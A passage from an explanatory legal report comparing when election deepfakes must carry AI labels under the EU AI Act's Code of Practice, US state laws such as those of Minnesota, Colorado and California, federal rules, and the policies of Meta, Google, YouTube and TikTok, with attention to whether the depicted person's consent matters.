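The Act doesn't prescribe a design for the label, but the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, sets one for those who choose to follow it. One part of the Code covers marking by providers and the other labelling by deployers. It creates no duties beyond those in the Act. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and other groups, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

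The main element for deployers is an EU icon made of the capital letters "AI". It has three variants: a basic one, one for fully generated content and one for content that AI has partly modified. According to the law firm Philip Lee, a fully AI-generated video of a politician takes the "generated" icon, and an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in takes the "modified" one. The basic icon satisfies the Code, though the Commission's user tests found that people recognised it better with text beside it, as CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports. Deployers may use another clear label instead. The Slovenian regulator AKOS likewise treats labelling as binding and the EU icon as optional in Slovenia.

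The Code is more specific than the Act about placement. A label on an image or video should appear where people will notice it without searching, such as a top corner. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer at the start, and long or live video should repeat the label at intervals, DLA Piper explains. Signatories should embed the label in the content unless the interface can display it on top, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). An embedded label is more likely to remain when a voter downloads and forwards a political clip.

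Providers who sign commit to at least two layers of marking for most content, usually signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The watermark may survive if an upload strips out the metadata. Providers must also offer a tool that detects their marks, free to journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and by 2 February 2027 they must adopt a way for different companies' watermark detection to work together.

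According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it the next day. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but regulators will focus on whether a signatory does what the Code requires, and may reduce a fine if it does. An organisation that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the duties, and can expect more requests for information.

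By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, which built Wexton's voice, was not on the list. The 219 signatories of the deployers' part included several offices of the advertising agency McCann and some Greek and Lithuanian news publishers. None was recognisable by name as a political party, so for now campaign videos are more likely to follow the Code because an agency signed it than because a party did.

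### Dates, fines and enforcement

Providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking output. Providers of newer systems and all deployers had no transition period. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) trace the delay for older systems to Article 111(4), which the EU added in that year's amendments to the Act. A campaign that used an older tool in September may therefore have received an unmarked file, but it still had to label the video.

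Deepfakes generated before 2 August need no label. The Commission is stricter about AI-written text on matters of public interest, which needs a label if it is published on or after that date, even if it was generated earlier. It does not apply this rule to deepfakes, so a party could apparently generate a video in July, release it during an autumn campaign and leave it unlabelled, although the Commission encourages labels on such material. Anyone who does this would need a reliable record of when the file was made.

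Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for businesses, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. When setting a fine, regulators must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was negligent or deliberate, and how far the offender cooperated.

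National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, will handle most cases. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises certain systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a politician who appears in an unlabelled deepfake or a voter deceived by one the politician approved.

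The Commission's published guidance on Article 50, some of it updated in November 2026, mentions no fine or investigation under the article. This is weak evidence that there have been none, since national authorities may announce their own cases. By the start of December, the deployer's duty had applied for only four months, so courts had had little time to consider interpretations such as the broad reading of "existing".

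### Platforms and paid political advertising

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, partly fills the gap left by the AI Act's exemption for private users. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure, which is to mark realistic fakes prominently and give users a simple way to flag them. Unlike the AI Act, the provision covers fakes made with any tool. It can also reach a deepfake that a supporter posted as a private individual, because the platform applies the marking. But platforms may choose among the listed measures, so the provision doesn't guarantee a label on any particular video. As under the AI Act, the depicted person's consent makes no difference.

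Regulation 2024/900 requires paid political advertisements to carry a notice that they are political and to name their sponsor. As adopted in 2024, it also requires anyone who uses personal data to target an online political advertisement to disclose whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. That disclosure would not reveal that a candidate's voice had been cloned. A party that pays to run a deepfake therefore needs both the sponsor notice under this regulation and the AI label under Article 50(4).

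### Where consent still matters

A label doesn't make a deepfake lawful. The European Commission says a deployer who depicts an identifiable living person must also comply with the GDPR, including its duty to inform that person about the processing of their data. National laws on personality rights, which protect a person's image and voice, also apply. Consent can decide the outcome under these laws, but it isn't always necessary. The GDPR has other legal bases for processing, and France's criminal provision on deepfakes of identifiable people makes an exception where the artificial origin is obvious or disclosed. The AI Act's lighter disclosure rule for satire doesn't protect against claims under these laws.

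A deepfake can therefore comply with the labelling rule and still violate its subject's rights, or the reverse. If a party publishes a fabricated speech by an opponent under a large "AI" icon, it has met Article 50(4), but the opponent may still have a claim over the use of his or her face. A platform that receives a complaint that the video is illegal should ignore the label when deciding. If a mayor in the EU sent residents calls in a clone of the mayor's own voice, as Eric Adams did in New York, the mayor would have no complaint about the use of the voice, but the city would breach Article 50(4) with the first unlabelled call.

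## When a label is required under US state election laws

American law has no general counterpart to Article 50(4), so whether a campaign must label a deepfake of its own candidate depends mostly on the state where voters will see it. In Minnesota, a video made with the candidate's consent falls outside the state's deepfake offence and needs no label. Florida's law usually doesn't cover a friendly video because nobody meant to injure a candidate. In Michigan, the candidate's consent makes no difference. In California, consent allows a campaign to publish, with a label, a video that the law would otherwise forbid in the last month before an election.

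### How many states have a law

Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, and Montana became the 25th in 2025, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states with laws in effect by 7 August 2026, not including California and Hawaii, whose laws the courts had permanently blocked. California rewrote its blocked section in September, which brings the number in force to 30 if the new text stands.

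Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists new laws in 2025 from Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota, Montana, Nevada, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania. Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana followed between March and June 2026. Adding those five to the 28 states that Ballotpedia counted in January gives 33, while NCSL counts 31, so the trackers evidently use different definitions of an election deepfake law. A campaign should check the state's own code before relying on any count.

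Both chambers of Georgia's legislature passed versions of a deepfake bill in March 2025, but the bill failed in January 2026, so the Ossoff ads did not need a label there.

### Where lack of consent is part of the rule

The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* (section 609.771) makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake "without the consent of the depicted individual" if the person sharing it knows it is a deepfake, or recklessly disregards whether it is, and intends to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election".

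The offence is broad because intent to influence the result includes intent to help the candidate win. A volunteer who publishes a flattering deepfake for that purpose commits a crime if the candidate did not agree to its release. A campaign could also commit the offence against its own candidate. If the team behind the hospital video published it in Minnesota during the pre-election window, the vague photo-shoot release would probably not protect them. But if the candidate had approved the video's release, the campaign would need no label, even if many voters mistook it for a real recording.

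The Minnesota statute has no safe harbour for labelled media, so a label does not by itself make the media lawful without the subject's consent. It has no exemption for satire either, although it covers only media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. A publisher could argue that a conspicuous label makes a video unbelievable, but nothing in the statute guarantees that the argument would succeed.

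The law is less clear when a publisher honestly but wrongly believes that the depicted person agreed. The statute requires knowledge or recklessness about whether the item is a deepfake, but doesn't clearly require it about consent. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) instead describes the offence as covering people who knew or should have known that the deepfake "was made without" consent. A court could well require some awareness on both points, since the penalty can include jail, but a campaign that relies on a party official's word about consent takes a risk. The same summary gives the window as 90 days before an election, but under the current code the offence applies within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting has started.

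Indiana uses consent to decide which media need a label. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1133* (2024) defines "fabricated media" to include a recording that someone "altered without the individual's consent" and a lifelike imitation "created without the individual's consent". Either counts only if a reasonable person would be unable to detect the change or imitation. If a campaign communication includes fabricated media depicting a candidate, whoever paid for the communication must add the words "Elements of this media have been digitally altered or artificially generated." A video must show these words throughout.

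Minnesota's rule depends on consent to dissemination and Indiana's on consent to alteration or creation, so the two can give opposite results. If a candidate lets staff make a cloned speech for an internal test and a staff member releases it without asking, the file needs no label in Indiana because the candidate agreed to its creation, but the release could be a crime in Minnesota. If a volunteer instead makes a video without asking, and the candidate likes it and pays to run it as an advertisement, Minnesota's offence does not apply because the candidate consented to the dissemination. Indiana's definition still covers the video because the candidate had not consented when it was made. An Indiana court might accept the later approval, but the campaign can avoid the question by adding the label.

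In Indiana, a depicted candidate can sue the payer and the sponsor of a communication for damages, an injunction and legal costs. The candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the communication contained fabricated media, which presumably includes proving the lack of consent. The state's definition of fabricated media also covers AI-generated people who resemble no real person, but a label is required only when the media depicts a candidate. An AI-generated fictional nurse who praises a health policy would therefore usually need no label in Indiana, but would need one in Europe.

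After losing its election deepfake law in court, Hawaii passed a law in July 2026 that prohibits deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent, according to Axios. The new law isn't specific to elections.

### Where the publisher's intent decides

Florida's label law does not mention consent. According to Public.Law's *Use of artificial intelligence*, the law covers political advertisements containing generative AI content that appears to show "a real person performing an action that did not actually occur", if the maker intended "to injure a candidate or to deceive regarding a ballot issue". A campaign that clones its own candidate's voice for a positive advertisement normally has neither intention, so it needs no label.

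Florida's law can require a label even when the depicted person consented, because that person and the injured candidate can be different people. For example, a retired governor might let a political group clone his or her voice for an advertisement attacking a candidate. The advertisement would need a label because it depicts a real person doing something that never happened and the group intends to injure a candidate. The same would apply if an actor who supports a ballot measure agreed to appear in a deepfake meant to deceive voters about it.

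Arizona's law is narrower. FindLaw's *Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* (2025) defines a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" as one that depicts a candidate with "the intent to injure the reputation of the candidate" and is calculated to mislead a reasonable person. The governor's attack would need no label there unless the governor was also on the ballot, and a candidate's flattering video of himself or herself would not need one either. The law applies in the 90 days before an election. The creator may choose the label's wording as long as it clearly conveys that the media includes AI-generated content. Each day of distribution without a label brings a civil penalty.

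Montana's 2025 law resembles Arizona's except for the end of its definition. In the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* (2025), a deepfake must depict a candidate or party with the intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". Those last words could cover media made with the subject's consent. For example, a candidate might approve a speech in cloned, fluent Spanish so that voters will think he or she speaks the language. The campaign doesn't intend to injure the candidate, but it does intend to deceive voters, so on a literal reading the speech needs a label.

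A court might read the words more narrowly, to cover only deception that resembles an attack on someone's reputation. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) supports that reading because it describes a deepfake as "comparable to forcing a person to say or do something" under threat, which fits only media made without the subject's consent. But courts usually give a preamble less weight than the operative text, so a campaign that has approved its own video would be wise to label it.

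The label must say, in effect, that AI has "significantly edited" the media and that the result "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", which is awkward for a campaign whose candidate agreed to the video. The rule applies from 60 days before voting begins, rather than 60 days before election day. It binds people and organisations "working in an official election capacity", a phrase the act does not define. Anyone who sues must be "aggrieved", and a candidate who agreed to the video is unlikely to qualify, so enforcement is more likely to come through a complaint to the state's commissioner of political practices. A third finding against the same offender can lead to a felony prosecution and up to two years in prison.

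Texas law also relies on intent but has no exemption for labelled videos. Its 2019 offence covers a video made with intent to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that did not occur. The maker must also intend to injure a candidate or influence the result, and must cause the video to be published within 30 days of the election. The text makes no exception for consent, so an approved video that the campaign meant to pass off as a real recording could be a crime. A label would still help as evidence that the campaign did not intend to deceive.

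Sources disagree about which states ban deceptive deepfakes outright. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* names Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as states that prohibit them even with a label, while Axios lists Oregon among the states that require disclosure. Maryland's ban, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies all year. It covers realistic impersonation "with the intent to deceive voters", the phrase the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) uses to describe such laws, and only the state can enforce it.

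### Where the law applies whoever agreed

Colorado requires a label whether or not the distributor intends harm. Section 1-46-103, as published by FindLaw (2025), covers a communication about a candidate that includes a deepfake if the distributor knows, or recklessly disregards, that "the depicted candidate did not say or do" what the media shows. A campaign that clones its candidate's voice knows the candidate never made the recording, so the recording needs a label in the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election, even if the candidate wrote the script.

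The campaign would be straining the statute's wording if it argued that a candidate "says" a speech by approving it, because the test concerns what the candidate said or did, and the statute has no exception for approval. The argument is stronger for a faithful dub of a real speech into another language, because the candidate did express those ideas, but the candidate still didn't speak the dubbed words.

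Colorado's label must be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. It must state that the media "has been edited" and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The file's metadata must also contain the statement, the name of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time it was made. A campaign that buys a finished video from an agency should therefore get those details in writing. Satire and parody are exempt, and so is a performance that depends on a human impersonator.

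Michigan's duty is wider still, because it applies even when no real person is depicted. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* covers any paid advertisement about a candidate, election or ballot question that contains an image, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" by AI. A paid campaign ad would need a label if it used a generated handshake between two people who do not exist in place of stock footage. The duty applies all year but only to paid advertising, so it doesn't cover a supporter's unpaid post, whether or not the candidate approved.

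Michigan requires a video with sound to carry both a written and a spoken notice, which may explain why the advertisement attacking Abdul El-Sayed had both. The required wording can mislead, because the notice must state that AI generated the advertisement "in whole or substantially" even when only one short clip is synthetic. A separate Michigan law from 2023 covers deceptive media intended to harm a candidate, so a deepfake made for that purpose can violate both laws.

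The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) requires a campaign video to display a notice throughout each portion that contains synthetic media. The wording depends on whether AI generated the picture, the sound or both. A real video of a candidate with a cloned voice would carry the words "This audio content generated by AI", which tells viewers which part is synthetic, unlike the vague notice on Ken Paxton's Talarico ad. Audio advertisements must say "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and end. The act covers both express advocacy and issue advertising, and an intentional violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000. It has no exemption for satire, though the state's ethics commission may create limited exceptions by rule.

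Utah uses nearly the same wording, according to Counsel Stack. DataGuidance explains that the Utah law covers communications that a campaign committee, party or similar body pays for and that aim to influence a vote. These need a label if generative AI substantially produced the content, regardless of the candidate's approval or the publisher's motive. Anyone running the same video, made with the subject's consent, in Colorado, Michigan, Wisconsin and Utah would need a different label for each state or several notices at once.

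### California's rule for candidates who portray themselves

California has addressed consented media directly since 2024, when AB 2839 allowed candidates to portray themselves saying or doing things they had not said or done, if they labelled the result. After a court blocked that law, the legislature rewrote it as AB 502. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 19 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The new law's pre-election window for the November midterms opened on 4 October.

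*AB 502*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), prohibits anyone from knowingly distributing certain election communications "with malice" in the 30 days before an election. The ban covers communications in which a realistic fake shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, if it "would be material to a voter's electoral decisions". Malice here means knowing that the content is false or recklessly disregarding the truth, so it requires no ill will towards the person depicted. "A candidate portraying themselves" is exempt only if the content includes a label.

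The exception matters more than it did in 2024. The earlier law covered fakes that would probably damage a candidate's good name or chances of winning, or weaken public trust in an election through falsehood. A flattering clone of the campaign's own candidate would seldom do either, so the campaign could usually have left it unlabelled. AB 502 replaced the harm test with a materiality test, and a flattering video may matter a great deal to voters. A candidate who appears to speak fluent Vietnamese, or to be in better health than they are, gives voters a reason to change their minds. California now requires a label on such a video during the 30-day period.

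The label must read "This video has been manipulated" (or "image" or "audio"), or use the state's separate wording for committee advertisements. On video it must stay on screen throughout, in Arial type at least 4% of the height or width of the display, whichever is less. In an audio-only recording, a speaker must read it at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

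Media made without the subject's consent has no equivalent safe harbour. The bill's official digest describes the earlier label exemption in general terms, but under the operative text the ordinary label protects only candidates who portray themselves. An attack ad is exempt if it is labelled as satire or parody, or if a reasonable person would understand it that way. Any other publisher would have to argue that a prominent notice stops the video from falsely appearing authentic and so takes it outside the definition of deceptive content.

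AB 502 also prohibits material deepfakes of elected officials in connection with an election, but its exception for self-portrayal mentions only candidates. If a sitting governor who isn't on the ballot agreed to let a campaign clone his or her voice for an endorsement, then on a literal reading the campaign could not publish it in the last 30 days before the election, even with a label and the governor's signed consent. A court would probably look for a way around that result, but it would be safer for the governor to record the endorsement personally.

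The depicted individual, any candidate or committee participating in the election, or an elections official can seek an injunction or damages. An opponent can therefore sue even when the depicted person consented, as when a candidate publishes an unlabelled clone of himself or herself. Under the new text, ordinary recipients can no longer sue.

Two other California laws apply. AB 2355, from 2024, requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. This duty applies whether or not the depicted person consented. An older law prohibits intentionally distributing fake audio or video of a candidate to deceive voters or damage the candidate's reputation, unless it is labeled. That law was due to expire, but AB 686 extends it to 1 January 2031, according to the California Assembly Elections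 Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026). The governor signed AB 686 on the same day as AB 502.

The table sets California's new text beside the Minnesota, Florida and Michigan statutes.

| | Minnesota 609.771 | Florida 106.145 | Michigan 169.259 | California 20012, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Disseminating a deepfake without the depicted person's consent, to injure a candidate or influence an election | A political ad with AI content showing a real person doing something that did not occur, made to injure a candidate or deceive about a ballot issue | Any paid political ad containing media generated wholly or substantially by AI | Knowingly distributing, with malice, a realistic fake of a candidate, official or voting equipment that is material to votes or to confidence in the election |
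| **Window** | 90 days before a party nominating convention, and after absentee voting starts | None | None | 30 days before an election, and until 38 days after it for elections officials and voting equipment |
| **Label wording** | None | "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)" | A statement that AI generated the ad in whole or substantially | "This [image, audio or video] has been manipulated", or the label for committee ads |
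| **Safe harbour** | None | None, since the label is a duty | None, since the label is a duty | The label, for candidates portraying themselves, or a satire label |
| **Exemptions** | Broadcasters that federal law obliges to air a candidate's ad | None in the section | Satire and parody, news, paid broadcasters, and platforms and publications that notify advertisers of the rule | Obvious satire, labelled news, many broadcasters and online services |
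| **Penalty** | Usually up to 90 days in jail or $1,000, or both; up to five years or $10,000, or both, for a repeat within five years; a convicted state or local candidate forfeits the nomination or office | First-degree misdemeanour, plus civil penalties | Up to $250 for a first violation, then up to $1,000 each | Injunction, damages and legal fees |
| **Who may act** | Prosecutors; for an injunction, also the attorney general, the depicted person or an injured candidate | Anyone may complain to the Florida Elections Commission | The state; the section creates no private lawsuit | The depicted person, a candidate or committee in the election, or an elections official |

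### Federal election and broadcast rules

Federal law adds little to these duties. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance in federal races, declined to write a rule on deepfakes that Public Citizen had petitioned for. It instead issued an interpretive rule, in which it said that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses.

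The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation has two parts. A federal candidate, or the candidate's agent, may not fraudulently claim to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. Nobody may fraudulently claim to represent a candidate or party in order to raise money. Both parts cover false claims of authority, so a campaign that publishes an approved clone of its own candidate without a label does not violate them. An outside group can attack a senator with a deepfake without violating the first part, because the group is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent. The Federal Election Commission's interpretive rule on the ban doesn't require anyone to add a label.

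In July 2024 the FCC proposed a disclosure rule for political advertising on radio and television. Stations would have had to ask buyers whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if it did, disclose this on air and in their public files. The duty depended on the use of AI, so a candidate's approval would not have removed it. The proposal did not cover advertisements that run only online. Brendan Carr, a commissioner who dissented from the proposal, became the agency's chairman in January 2025. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley wrote that federal law "does not yet regulate" political advertisements containing AI-generated content.

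Broadcast stations may not censor the advertisements of legally qualified candidates, which is why Minnesota and California exempt stations that federal law requires to carry a candidate's message. A campaign therefore can't expect the station to catch a missing label, and remains responsible for including one. Stations have more freedom to refuse an advertisement from an outside group.

It is unsettled whether state label laws bind candidates for Congress or the presidency. Elias Law Group, discussing Michigan's laws, sees "material questions" about whether the Federal Election Campaign Act overrides them in federal races. The Act supersedes state law "with respect to election to Federal office", but FEC regulations leave states free to punish voting fraud and similar offences. Michigan's label rule is part of the state's campaign finance act and resembles the disclosures that federal law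 already controls. Minnesota's criminal offence looks easier to defend as a law against fraud. A Senate campaign that omits a label on the theory that federal law overrides the state rule would risk violating state law if a court disagreed.

Congress has not settled the question. Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues from both parties reintroduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in 2025. It would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. In August 2026, Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won control of the chamber.

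Some federal politicians want to remove the state rules. The House's 2025 version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act included a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for legislation to override many of them. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* reports that the administration and some Republicans in Congress were still trying to block state laws when Maryland's law was signed in May 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so campaigns must still follow state label rules unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

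## What platforms and AI toolmakers require

Campaigns must follow platform rules as well as state law, and those rules can require a notice where the law does not. Georgia law let Senate Leadership Fund run its deepfakes of Jon Ossoff without a label, but Meta's rules would require a group running such ads on Facebook to disclose the AI. In the United States, companies largely choose these rules themselves. A federal court blocked AB 2655, a California law that would have made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a legal reason to mark realistic fakes.

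Most platforms require a label whether or not the depicted person consented. Consent matters more when a company decides whether to take a video down or let a customer generate it. Both patterns have exceptions, some of which affect campaigns that clone their own candidate.

### Paid political advertising

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to disclose photorealistic images or video, or realistic audio, if they used another company's generative AI tools to show a real person saying or doing something that person did not say or do. The duty also covers realistic people who do not exist, such as an AI-generated nurse, and realistic events that did not happen. The rule has no exception for consent, so the hospital video would need disclosure even if the candidate had approved the final cut.

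Meta narrowed the rule when it revised the page for June 2026. The earlier wording covered media that an advertiser had "digitally created or altered" by any means. The new wording covers only the use of third-party generative AI tools, so an advertiser who splices a politician's words by hand no longer has to tell Meta. According to Meta (2025), the company itself labels images and videos that its own AI tools create or significantly edit, either beside the word "Sponsored" or in the ad's three-dot menu.

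Since 1 June 2026 Meta has also used software to detect third-party AI in ads. Meta labels the ads it detects "AI Info" in the "About this ad" panel, which viewers reach through the same menu. Few voters are likely to look there, and most of the state laws described above require words in the ad itself. Meta tells advertisers to comply with those laws separately. A campaign that relied only on Meta's panel in Michigan or Wisconsin would break the state rule.

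Google's *Political content* policy requires advertisers to tick a box marked "Altered or synthetic content" for any election ad that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) introduced this checkbox, though election advertisers already had to disclose synthetic content. Once the box is ticked, Google adds a notice to ads that play before or during videos, and to ads in mobile feeds and Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. In every other format, advertisers must both tick the box and add a prominent notice themselves. Google suggests wording such as "This audio was computer generated."

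Google's policy exempts changes that are "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad", such as cropping, colour correction and removing red eye. A campaign that dubbed a real speech into Spanish in the candidate's cloned voice would have a weak case for this exemption. The claims stay the same, but Google gives making a person appear to say something they didn't say as an example of what advertisers must disclose. The policy doesn't mention the depicted person's consent.

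Google's definition of a US election ad covers federal, state and territorial candidates and officeholders, parties at those levels, and state or territorial ballot measures, but not city politics. An ad in which a mayoral candidate speaks through an AI clone therefore seems to fall outside Google's disclosure rule, unless it also features a covered candidate, officeholder, party or ballot measure.

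Political parties cannot pay Meta or Google to run a deepfake ad in the European Union. The only political ads Meta accepts there are voting information from election authorities, and Google bars political advertising as Regulation 2024/900 defines it, apart from some official information.

TikTok refuses a much wider range of political ads. The March 2023 version of its *Integrity and Authenticity* guidelines barred paid political promotion by politicians and parties, including payments to creators who support or oppose a candidate. TikTok's advertising rules on AI therefore matter to campaigns mainly as evidence of how the company views consent.

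### Advertisers who fail to disclose

Meta rejects an ad if it decides that the advertiser should have disclosed the use of AI and did not. Repeated failures may bring further penalties, which the policy does not specify. A rejection can do more harm late in a US campaign because Meta blocks new political ads in the last week and allows older ones only if they have already appeared at least once (Meta, 2026). If Meta pulled an ad for non-disclosure that week, a corrected version would probably count as new, so the campaign could not run it before the vote.

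Google is slower to punish advertisers, promising to warn them at least seven days before it suspends their accounts for breaking the policy. An advertiser that first leaves the disclosure box unticked in the week before polling day would therefore keep its account at least until then, although Google can still disapprove the ad.

### Ordinary posts

Most of what supporters share is unpaid, and different rules apply to it. Meta requires people to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally, and may penalise those who don't. The requirement does not cover still images, so a supporter could post the fabricated family photograph of Abdul El-Sayed without labelling it, although Meta may add a label if its systems detect AI. The same picture in a paid political ad would need disclosure.

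Meta also requires a label whether or not the subject consented. Its examples of content that needs one include "a reel narrated with a realistic AI-generated voiceover", so a candidate who narrates a video with a clone of his or her own voice has to label it.

YouTube, which Google owns, treats that case the opposite way. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, but it lists "cloning one's own voice to create voiceovers or dubs" among the minor edits that need no disclosure. An earlier version, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, made the distinction more explicit by requiring creators to disclose cloning "someone else's voice" for the same purposes.

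This is the clearest exception to the rule that labels are required regardless of consent. It covers only a person's own voice, so a party that clones its leader's voice with permission does not qualify. A candidate's own channel is a harder case because staff usually run it, but a dub of a real speech there probably qualifies. The hospital video probably does not, because both its picture and its sound present the candidate making a promise that he or she never made.

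The exemption also does not extend to ads. A candidate could upload a Spanish dub in his or her own cloned voice to YouTube without a label. If the campaign then ran the same file as a YouTube ad, Google's election policy would require the campaign to tick the disclosure box, and Google would show viewers a notice.

In May 2026, YouTube made its labels for realistic AI content easier to see. The label used to appear mainly in the expanded description, with a more prominent one on some videos about sensitive subjects such as elections. It now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube also began adding labels itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI that a creator has not declared. Creators can usually reverse such a label, but not if they used YouTube's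 own tools or if the file carries C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording how a file was made. Creators who consistently fail to disclose AI content may lose the video or their share of advertising revenue.

TikTok's current rule resembles Meta's but goes beyond labelling. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a 2026 clause that requires clear labels when AI realistically depicts people or scenes, and bars AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance". These requirements are separate, so a misleading video may break TikTok's rule even if it is labelled and the person depicted approved it.

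Under its 2023 wording, the rule on synthetic and manipulated media at X, formerly Twitter, covered media that was significantly and deceptively altered, or deceptively shared, and that was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues or serious harm. X could label or remove such posts, but it allowed satire that did not cause significant confusion about the media's authenticity. The rule did not consider whether the depicted person had consented, so an approved clone could break it by misleading enough people, while a hostile but obvious fake would not.

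### Removal when the depicted person objects

YouTube has the most developed removal process. Its privacy guidelines let people report a video in which someone has used AI to alter or generate their voice or image "without your permission". When deciding whether to remove the video, YouTube also considers whether the content is realistic, whether viewers can identify the person, whether the uploader disclosed the AI, and whether the video has value as parody, satire or public interest. It gives weight to depictions of public figures in sensitive behaviour, such as crime, violence or endorsing a political candidate.

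A fabricated endorsement is a strong case for removal. The Ossoff beauty-treatment ads would be a weaker one because they are mockery about a subject of public debate. Disclosure can help an uploader keep a video online even if it was made without the subject's consent, but under the NO FAKES Act disclosure would not be a defence.

Complaints must normally come from the person depicted or their legal representative, but YouTube also lets a close family member complain on behalf of someone who has died. Suharto's children could have complained this way about a copy of the Golkar video on YouTube. Annadurai's close relatives could have done the same about Vijay's video of him, but the DMK, the party he founded, could not.

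Politicians can also use YouTube's likeness detection tool to find such videos. YouTube first offered it to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in 2025. It opened a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists on 10 March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). In May it announced access for all eligible adults, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Will Help You Find Videos Featuring Your AI Clone* (2026).

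To enrol, a candidate submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then scans each new upload once for matches, and the candidate can request removal, make a copyright claim or leave the video alone. Because the scan covers only new uploads and verification can take five days, enrolling after a deepfake has spread does little good. The tool originally matched only faces. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes the voice matching added in September as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. That wording suggests that voice matching supplements face matching, so a cloned voice over archive footage, as in Imran Khan's speech, may still be hard to find.

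In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube warns that "detection does not guarantee removal" and says it will protect parody and satire of world leaders. The detection tool also cannot determine what a candidate agreed to. According to YouTube, managers and editors of a candidate's channel may file removal requests on the candidate's behalf without further verification. A staff member could therefore ask YouTube to remove a video that the candidate had approved for an allied group, and the group would need to have its signed release ready.

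TikTok's advertising policy has both a disclosure rule and a consent rule. *Misleading and false content*, last updated in September 2025, requires advertisers to label content that uses AI voice cloning to make its main subject say something they did not say, whether or not the subject gave permission. TikTok rejects or restricts ads that omit the label. A separate clause prohibits using a public figure's likeness "without their permission", particularly in misleading contexts.

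TikTok's rules for ordinary posts have moved towards allowing synthetic endorsements made with consent. In March 2023, TikTok barred synthetic likenesses of public figures in political endorsements, even with the figure's approval. The rules that TikTok (2024) released in April 2024 barred false endorsements by public figures instead. A synthetic endorsement that a politician has authorised is arguably not false.

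Meta is the exception on removal. Its 2026 midterms statement promises to remove impostor accounts, scam ads that exploit public figures' images, and false information about when, where and how to vote. A deepfake attack that a rival group posts under its own name fits none of these categories. Čejková writes in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* that the company's misinformation policy mentions AI only in connection with the duty to disclose it. For other misleading posts in the United States, Meta relies on Community Notes, which are written by users and appear only when contributors who usually disagree find them helpful. A politician who objects to a labelled Facebook video made without their consent may have better prospects under state law than under Meta's rules.

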